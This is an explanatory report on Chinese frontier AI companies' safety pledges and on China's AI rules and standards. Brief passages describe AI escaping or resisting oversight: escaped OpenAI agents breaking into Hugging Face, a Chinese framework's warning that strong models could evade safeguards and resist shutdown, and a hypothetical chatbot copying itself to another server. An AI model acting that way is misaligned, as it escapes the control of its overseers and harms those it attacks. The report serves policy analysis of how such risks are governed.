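# Safety commitments of China's frontier AI companies and their part in China's AI governance

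## The companies, the state bodies and the terms

China's frontier AI companies train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Some are old internet giants and others are start-ups founded since 2019. Since May 2024, several have made safety commitments, which are voluntary public promises about how they will develop, test or release their models. Some signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul that month. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. A few have since published internal risk policies, most recently DeepSeek on 3 December 2026. Outside bodies have also started to test the companies' models. Meanwhile, the Chinese state has been writing rules and standards for AI, often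 with the companies' help.

Readers need some background to judge what one of these companies has promised and whether it has kept that promise. A pledge, a legal duty and a technical recommendation can look alike in English translation, and a model that behaves well on its developer's website may behave differently once anyone can download it.

### The developers

The table covers the nine leading developers that the California research firm SemiAnalysis picked in its review of Chinese model releases up to September 2026, as listed in The Indian Express. Entries describe the position in early December 2026 unless a cell gives an earlier date.

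| Developer | Model family | Ownership | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM; newest is GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes up to GLM-5.3; GLM-5.4's weights to follow, no date |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V series; V4.1 Flash in service | Private; founder holds 67.4%; may list in 2027 | Yes, with internal approval for the stronger models |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Yes, for much of the family |
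| Tencent | Hunyuan | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes, under strict licences (2025) |
| ByteDance | Doubao and Seed | Private | Some models (2025) |
| Baidu | Ernie | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Yes, since Ernie 4.5 (June 2025) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi; K3 (2026) | Private; preparing to list | Yes |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes (2025) |
| StepFun | Step | Private start-up (2025) | Yes, after a closed start (2025) |

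TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported on 23 November that Zhipu had opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash dates from September. By December it was serving users on a large scale on Huawei chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

A company's ownership affects who could hold it to its commitments. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, still owns more than two thirds of the firm after its latest fundraising, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The nine companies are not wholly separate from one another. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* names Tencent among the biggest investors in DeepSeek's round.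 It also reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot are preparing for stock-market listings; a listed company has outside shareholders and must publish accounts.

### Why open weights change the safety problem

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. Most Chinese developers release at least some models this way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and others followed its example. StepFun sold only closed models until R1 appeared, according to Interconnects' *China's top 19 open model labs*. Baidu's chief executive had argued publicly for closed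 models, but in June 2025 the company released Ernie 4.5 as an open-weight model, a change that The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes to competitive pressure. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* describes nearly every notable Chinese model of that year as open source.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has several ways to limit misuse. Requests come through a website or an API (the interface through which software calls the model), and the company can filter them before they reach the model and filter the answers before they reach the user. It can also keep logs, notice an account that keeps asking for help with malware, and close the account. If somebody finds a way round the protections, the company can fix the flaw as soon as the next day.

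None of this machinery is in the weights. A person who downloads them gets only the model, with whatever tendency to refuse dangerous requests it learned in training, and can erode that tendency by training the model further. The developer can take the file off its own page, but every copy already made keeps working.

In Chinese reporting on DeepSeek's new policy, Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) likewise explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek has less control over later use once it releases the weights, and that the release does not include the guardrails on its servers. DeepSeek therefore assesses the risks of its hosted service and its weight releases separately. Before it releases a model's weights, it also repeats its tests with the service-layer protections switched off, which Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026) calls a "no-guardrail evaluation" in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. Because a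 downloaded model lacks those protections, a good score for a Chinese company's model on its website or API is weak evidence of how the downloaded version would perform.

Once a developer has released a model, the licence is its only remaining control over how others use it, and a weak one. With GLM-5.3, Zhipu dropped the permissive MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything, and began to require a safety review from providers with revenue above 10 billion dollars, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. A large cloud company with a legal department may comply, but the licence will not stop an anonymous group from running the model on rented machines.

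Openness can also help security, because anyone can inspect an open model and defenders can adapt one to their own needs without asking permission. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the model repository Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. Hugging Face used that model because the more tightly restricted American ones had proved less useful for the forensic work. DeepSeek argues that openness supports research and strengthens society's defences, and says it wrote its policy to keep those benefits while managing the risk.

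For several years the worry was also easier to set aside, because open models trailed the best closed ones by months, and closed models had already been doing the same things under supervision. Shen (2026) reported in July that recent Chinese releases had narrowed that gap considerably, and that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the global top three on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open models approach the leading closed systems in cyber and biological risk, China might judge them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

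The companies have begun to take different precautions when releasing models. Zhipu has said it will publish GLM-5.4's weights only after further safety work. DeepSeek now requires approval from an internal committee before it releases the weights of its stronger models. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Reducing a model's capabilities is one of the few precautions that remain in place after the weights are released, though a user with enough data and computing power could try to train the ability back in. Calling these companies "open" is therefore less simple than it was in 2025, because the version released, the timing and the terms can differ from model to model.

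### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English loosely separates. Safety usually means that a system does not hurt people, by accident or through misuse, while security usually means protection against attackers and, by extension, national security. Translators have to choose between the two words, and their choice can change what a promise appears to mean.

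English writers, for example, translate *anquan* as "security" in the name of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, but as "safety" in the title of its best-known AI document, the "AI Safety Governance Framework".

The difficulty is greater in company statements. *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that Zhipu will open the API for GLM-5.4 once it has completed an *anquan pinggu* (安全评估). A Western reader who sees this translated as "safety evaluation" will picture tests of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and will assume Zhipu volunteered for them as a precaution. But the phrase can also be translated as "security assessment", the ordinary English term for something Chinese regulators already require of companies that offer generative AI to the public, so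 Zhipu may be complying with the law. The notice is consistent with both readings.

Translations of pledges suffer from the same problem. A company that promises *anquan* testing could keep its word by checking for banned political content, for leaks of personal data, or for signs that a model might act against its operators' instructions. "Safety" makes the promise look closer to Western pledges than it may be; "security" can make a serious commitment on dangerous capabilities look like censorship. The way out is usually to ignore the word and look for the risks named beside it. DeepSeek's policy causes no such trouble, since it lists four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports. (Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways its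 operators cannot readily stop or reverse.)

### The state bodies

Six bodies come up repeatedly. Two have governmental authority, and the other four supply expertise, standards or a meeting place.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees online content, data and algorithms, and is the main regulator of generative AI services.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), or simply the industry ministry, makes industrial policy and has a large role in technical standards.
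- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry with practical expertise in AI testing and standards.
- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a semi-official industry body linked to CAICT, and the Chinese AI Safety Commitments are its project.
- TC260 is the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards.
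- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, CAICT among them, that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that CnAISDA is not a government agency and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. It also finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model tend to lack the power to act on the result, and the agencies with that power lack the specialists. No single Chinese body has both the expertise and the authority. A favourable test by CAICT is therefore not permission to release a model. Clearance from the CAC is poor evidence that anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities because, according to SemiAnalysis, China's binding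 rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

### Four kinds of text and who can enforce them

A voluntary pledge is a promise that a company signs, usually alongside other companies. The Seoul commitments and the Chinese AI Safety Commitments are both voluntary pledges. Regulators cannot fine a company just for breaking a pledge, so the penalty is embarrassment if someone notices.

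A company's safety framework is more detailed. It is a written procedure that links tests for dangerous capabilities to decisions about training, release and safeguards. It typically sets thresholds, which are the test results or capability levels at which the company must take stronger measures or hold a model back. It may also name red lines, which are levels of risk that the company says it must never reach. The company enforces the framework itself and can change it at any time. At DeepSeek, a science and technology ethics committee is responsible for enforcement. It has at least seven people, drawn from the management, safety, legal and other teams, with outside experts by invitation. Liu notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will follow their own rules when safety and commercial interest conflict.

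A recommended standard comes from an official committee such as TC260, but compliance is legally optional. Chinese national standards of this type carry the prefix GB/T, while mandatory ones carry GB. A recommended standard still has real force when a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve a service, or when a law or contract refers to it. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document with no such prefix, has less force. Its third version, of September 2026, warns that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to Actualno. But the framework attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capability, according to SemiAnalysis.

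Binding rules are laws, regulations and mandatory standards, and the state can act against a company that does not comply with them. The CAC's strongest power is its control over market entry, since generative AI services get clearance mainly through its filing and registration system. This control has delayed product launches. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and several major products came out only after those rules took effect that August, according to CNA. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

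A safety measure that a company adopts voluntarily may later become a duty. Zhipu chose to strengthen GLM-5.4's safeguards before releasing the weights, and Xataka reports that some Chinese researchers want to make that step the norm for every open model. If it became a duty, taking it would be weaker evidence of a company's own caution.

### Five questions to ask of any company

1. What has it signed? The name on a pledge, the date and the exact wording all matter, because companies signed different texts at different times.
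2. What must it do? A company deserves no credit for volunteering something that the law already requires.
3. What has it written down? A pledge to manage severe risks means little until the company says which test results would make it stop.
4. What has it tested? The usual place to look is the model card or system card, a document published with a model that describes it and, in fuller versions, reports its safety tests.
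5. What have others found? This calls for third-party evaluation, a test by a body other than the developer, whether or not the developer pays for it.

The fourth question needs care because a company may test a model and not publish the results. A model card without test results therefore does not prove that nobody ran the tests. Outside testers can provide some of the missing results, and they do not need the company's permission if the model's weights are open.

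## What the companies have signed

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed the Seoul commitments. Those three and 14 others, including DeepSeek, signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The two texts share much of their vocabulary, but only the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and to stop if they could not bring a model's risk below that level. It therefore matters which text a company has signed, and the lists of signatories are easy to misread.

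### The names on each list

The British government published the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer does not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest.

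The list of signatories grew on 7 February 2025, according to the update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reports that the new signatories were MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. 01.AI makes open-source language models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive. Older copies of the text are still in circulation, including one from September 2024 in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). That copy has only the first 16 names, so it omits MiniMax.

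Companies on the Chinese list signed under their registered names, which makes some of them hard to find. The English version, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology". Searching the page for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. ByteDance appears only through Volcano Engine, its cloud-computing arm, which leaves some doubt about whether the commitments bind the rest of the group.

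| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| 01.AI | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| Baidu | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | No | Through Volcano Engine |
| Moonshot AI | No | Not among the first 17 |
| StepFun | No | Not among the first 17 |

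The other nine signatories of the Chinese text are Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Several of them mainly sell AI applications or run networks, so not all 17 signatories are frontier developers. The AIIA called these the first companies to sign, so others could be added later.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

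In the main commitment, which comes before the numbered clauses, signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, to show how they were keeping their promises. They were to do so before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the easiest part of the text to check because it sets a deadline and calls for a public document.

Under Clause I, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what each model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so the clause does not require an independent test of every model.

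Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is getting. The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. A promise to avoid "serious harm" would not meet this requirement because no one could say what test result counted as crossing the threshold.

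Under Clause III, signatories explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights against theft.

The strongest promise is in clause IV. A company that finds a model's risk at or above a threshold may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below that threshold. In the extreme case, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

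Suppose a company has set its threshold at giving a person with basic laboratory training real help in making a pathogen, and its new model crosses that threshold. The company could add filters and test again. If the filters worked, it could offer the model through its website and still keep its commitment. But the filters stay on the company's servers, so releasing the weights could still pose an intolerable risk. Clause IV would then require the company to withhold them. All three Chinese signatories make open-weight models, so they could realistically face this situation. The company itself would judge the risk, because clause IV depends on what the signatories "assess" and gives outside bodies no say in the decision.

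The remaining clauses concern upkeep and openness:

- Clause V commits companies to keep improving their methods.
- Clause VI commits them to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
- Clause VII calls for public reporting on all of the above, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial material. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments.
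- Clause VIII has them explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their compliance, "if at all".

Zhipu's home government is China's, so clause VII would allow the company to give the Chinese authorities a detailed account of its tests, and foreign readers might never know. The clause's exception does not excuse a company from publishing a framework.

Signatories have two other ways to avoid or loosen their commitments. The commitments cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose model lags behind could argue that it is not yet covered. Signatories may also change their approach over time if they publish the change and their reasons.

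Apart from the numbered clauses, the companies affirmed a list of current good practices. They would red-team their models (have people attack them to find weaknesses) internally and with outsiders, looking for severe and novel threats. They would also protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Much of the resemblance to China's commitments comes from this list.

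### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

The AIIA's text of December 2024 has six commitments and no deadline.

In Commitment I, which covers organisation, a company promises to name a leader responsible for *anquan*, set up specialised teams and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises to define "realistic" risk baselines and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases models as open source. Neither "realistic" nor "appropriate" is defined. DeepSeek's later rule that an internal committee must approve the release of its stronger models' weights would count as an appropriate measure, but much weaker measures might also count.

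In commitment II, companies promise to have red-teaming experts test models before each release or update. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are sensible tests for a product that a hospital or bank might buy, but a company could do all of this without testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens.

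The companies' work on Chinese standards partly shows what they might test. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to standards that took effect in November 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to one of the standards checks, among other things, whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A signatory that ran those questions could truthfully report that it had done *anquan* testing.

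Commitments III and IV cover ordinary information security. Companies promise to protect training data against poisoning (planting corrupt examples to change what a model learns), and to encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise to monitor the hardware and software that run their models, try to break into their own systems, and prepare for incidents. These promises are more concrete than the rest, and an auditor could check most of them.

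Under Commitment V, on transparency, the companies promise to disclose their safety measures and describe their models' abilities, limits and risks in documentation or service agreements. Under Commitment VI, they promise to research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots or other machines). "Uncontrollable elements" is the closest the text comes to mentioning loss of control. The companies promise to assess such risks and share research findings, but not to act on anything alarming they find.

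### How far the two texts match

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Roles, responsibilities and resources (VI) | A named leader and specialised teams (I) | Close |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, with priority for general abilities and five sectors (II) | Partial |
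| Data | No clause | Protection of training and operational data (III) | Chinese text only |
| Infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response (IV) | Partial |
| Transparency | Models' abilities and limits; how the company carries out its commitments (VII) | Models' abilities, limits and risks; safety measures (V) | Close |
| Open-source release | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures (I) | Chinese text only |
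| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) | "Realistic" risk baselines (I) | Weak |
| Duty to halt | No development or deployment if risk stays above a threshold (IV) | None | Seoul only |
| Published framework | Yes, by February 2025 | None | Seoul only |

Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies' AI promises were converging. He cited shared promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, and sometimes identical wording. He also thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly, and the wording supports this. For example, Seoul signatories promise to build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese companies promise to contribute to "the most pressing challenges faced by society".

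The testing clause in the Chinese text names no severe threat, so Singer overstates its red-teaming commitment when he describes both texts as promising to test for severe threats. It also contains no promise of external red-teaming or of rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

Singer himself acknowledges the larger difference. He describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model crosses them, and the Chinese text has no real counterpart to this. A "baseline" might in principle serve as a threshold, but nothing in the text ties it to intolerable risk or to a decision about release. If the company in the pathogen example had signed only the Chinese commitments, it would need a safety team, some process for mitigation and a public statement of the risks. It could then release the model without breaking any specific promise.

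The two groups of companies have converged on how to organise and describe safety work, but hardly at all on when to stop. Singer plausibly suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul text on data and infrastructure. It also directly addresses open-source release, which the Seoul text does not, even though two of its signatories, Meta and Mistral, were releasing open-weight models.

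### The July 2025 framework and the dispute over DeepSeek

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutions announced the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework in the name of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, published the full text in Chinese and English four days later. The framework has seven commitments, and the first five are nearly the same as those of December 2024.

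In the seventh commitment, which is new, companies promise to take part in international dialogue on AI safety, share what they learn about identifying and reducing risks, and help with public education and skills training. The sixth has new language about preventing the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", without specifying which.

The July version also removed the sixth commitment's December reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and embodied intelligence, leaving only misuse. Misuse involves a person using a system for a bad purpose, but an agent may get out of control without anyone intending harm. The newer text is therefore weaker on loss of control, despite its greater emphasis on frontier risk. It still has no thresholds of intolerable risk and no duty to halt.

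The English version of the bilingual text usually translates *anquan* as "security and safety", which avoids choosing between the two. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community", so the two present the promise to different audiences.

Accounts differ on whether any companies had signed the framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by researchers who had studied CnAISDA, describes it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and some other important companies were conspicuously absent. A reader replied that the article was highly misleading because the framework was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader also linked to a page on CAICT's website and said that DeepSeek and other large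 companies had reported that same July on how they had carried out the first commitments.

The framework is a list of promises in the same form as the December text, and its preamble describes it as a code of conduct. But IT Home's report has no list of signatories, and the preamble names the members of CnAISDA, rather than any companies, as the initiators. The work plan is in a separate part of the announcement, where CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to put the framework into practice through "disclosure actions" and testing.

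DeepSeek's December 2024 signature still stands. Its absence in July is weak evidence of a retreat without a dated list of the companies that signed that month, because there may have been no second signing.

The reader's other claim, that companies had already reported on implementation, would matter more if the reports were detailed, but the reply does not describe their contents. Outsiders would learn very little from a truthful report that a company has a safety team and tests its models. A useful report would identify the models, the dangers tested for, the results and any release that the company delayed or changed. CAICT, which collects the reports, also runs the AIIA's secretariat and led the drafting of the framework, so it benefits if the scheme looks successful. Its planned testing could provide firmer evidence if CAICT published each company's results.

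### Other pledges of the same kind

Chinese industry bodies had been using this instrument for years. The AIIA, founded in October 2017, published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May 2019. The full translation in New America's *Translation* (2019) has 18 articles, most of them general principles such as fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. Article 5 is more specific, committing developers to ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control. The 2024 commitments have no equivalent, although AI systems had become far more capable by then.

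Such pledges can later shape regulation. Singer reports that the AIIA's recommendations of 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA pledge may therefore see its future legal duties early, and perhaps have a chance to influence them. This gives companies a reason to sign that has little to do with concern about catastrophic risk.

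The newest example comes from a different body, the China Internet Association, which in July 2026 released a self-regulatory pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode reported that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign. The pact deals with a real problem, since an agent that books travel or answers email needs access to private information. But it does not address testing for dangerous capabilities, so a count of safety pledges would give Tencent as much credit for signing it as for a promise about pathogens.

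### Signing and complying

Most leading Chinese developers have signed at least one of these documents, but people often mistake signing for compliance. Publication of the document required under the Seoul commitments is a better measure, because anyone can check it.

Many companies missed the deadline, in China and elsewhere. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that six of the first 16 signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These totals appear in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

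METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a simpler record of which companies have published a framework at all. The version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from December 2025 accounts for all 20 signatories:

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
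| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. AI Frontiers reached the same conclusion about the Chinese companies in 2025. The comparison is crude because it includes only three Chinese companies, and France's Mistral and the American company Inflection had not published frameworks either.

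Zhipu signed almost nine months before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before it, so little can be inferred from their missing the deadline. But Nvidia joined the same day, and although it still had no framework in METR's list from early 2025, it had published one by December.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company has kept its commitments either. METR's early list of publishers includes Meta and xAI, the latter with a draft, yet the Midas Project named both among the companies that had fallen short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of the twelve published frameworks, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. It also found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about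 18 per cent.

Companies can also weaken a promise after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI developers for an American non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". The Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they explain why, but a promise to stop only if rivals stop is hard to reconcile with clause IV, which has no exception for competition.

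These retreats make the Western record less impressive, but they do not excuse the missing Chinese frameworks. When a company rewrites a published promise, outsiders can compare the two versions and object to the changes. They could not do this with Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, still listed as a signatory without a published framework. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek either. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it had not committed to publishing one under them, but it published its risk policy on 3 December 2026, six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

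American companies' earlier promises to the White House raised a similar difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that companies should disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify. Neither the AIIA nor the Seoul organisers built such a check into their pledges, so the work falls to outside trackers, which make mistakes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's December 2025 list had no such framework, and neither did the institute's own index in summer 2026. Readers can check a claim that a company has a safety framework by finding the framework's title and date and opening the document.

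## What Chinese law and national standards require

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must file its algorithm, carry out a security assessment, label what the chatbot generates and report serious incidents. A company that only publishes a model's weights, or only uses the model in-house, has far fewer duties. Chinese officials have written a good deal about AI escaping human control, but nearly all of it is in non-binding guidance.

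### One chatbot from training to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a general-purpose chatbot and wants anyone in China to be able to use it. It meets these rules, roughly in this order:

| Step | Rule | In force since | Authority | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, article 7 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | Yes |
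| Algorithm filing | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 1 March 2022 | CAC and three other bodies | Yes |
| Security assessment | Interim Measures, article 17 | 15 August 2023 | CAC | Yes |
| Content tests | TC260's basic security requirements, now GB/T 45654-2025 | February 2024; national standard since 1 November 2025 | TC260 | No, but the assessment relies on them |
| Labels on generated content | Labelling measures, with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 | 1 September 2025 | CAC and three other bodies | Yes |
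| Incident reports | Measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents | 1 November 2025 | CAC | Yes |

The most important rules are the Interim Measures, and Article 7 requires a start-up to use lawful sources for its training data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. But the measures apply to those who provide a service, so the start-up has to account for its data only when it wants to launch.

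Article 17 covers generative services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. A provider must assess its own service and file its algorithm, applying through the CAC's provincial office. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that studies AI safety and governance, said in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the self-assessment is part of the filing and largely follows a technical document that TC260 issued that February.

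That document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The start-up must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer.

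TC260 also advised providers to watch for longer-term risks, which according to Ng included deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. But TC260 set no concrete tests for these risks and left them out of its first draft of the national standard in May 2024. The start-up could therefore meet every numerical target without finding out whether its model helps people make pathogens.

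The labelling rules, which the *AI Governance Handbook* also dates to September 2025, apply to the chatbot's output. They require a visible or audible label on much generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If the start-up markets its chatbot as a companion, it must also follow the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services. Those came into force in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre on industrial control security.

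Once the chatbot has launched, article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the start-up to stop any illegal output it finds, correct the model and tell the authorities. An ordinary network operator has four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident. On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued a practice guide on AI emergencies, which *AI Safety in China #23* (Concordia AI, 2025) summarises. The guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control, so it has no category for a chatbot that tries to copy itself to another server during a test.

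The CAC can order a provider to suspend its service, so these duties have force.

### What the Cybersecurity Law says about AI

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article 20, the law's first on AI, commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules, strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, and encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity.

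Article 20 assigns these tasks to the state. Concordia AI points out that the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what government will do, and concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. Article 20 therefore does not require developers to run any new safety tests. The amendment did, however, raise fines for existing cybersecurity offences, which apply to AI companies as they do to other network operators.

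The article could still give regulators a legal basis for more specific rules later. China has no general AI law, but the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Two groups of legal scholars have been drafting proposals. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess their foundation models for risks that could lead to catastrophe, and to take technical measures against them. *AI Safety in China #26* (Concordia AI, 2026) describes this proposal as an outline for a fourth version of the group's "model law" and says the group had not yet released the full text. The proposal is still far from becoming binding on companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek.

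### The rules for agents

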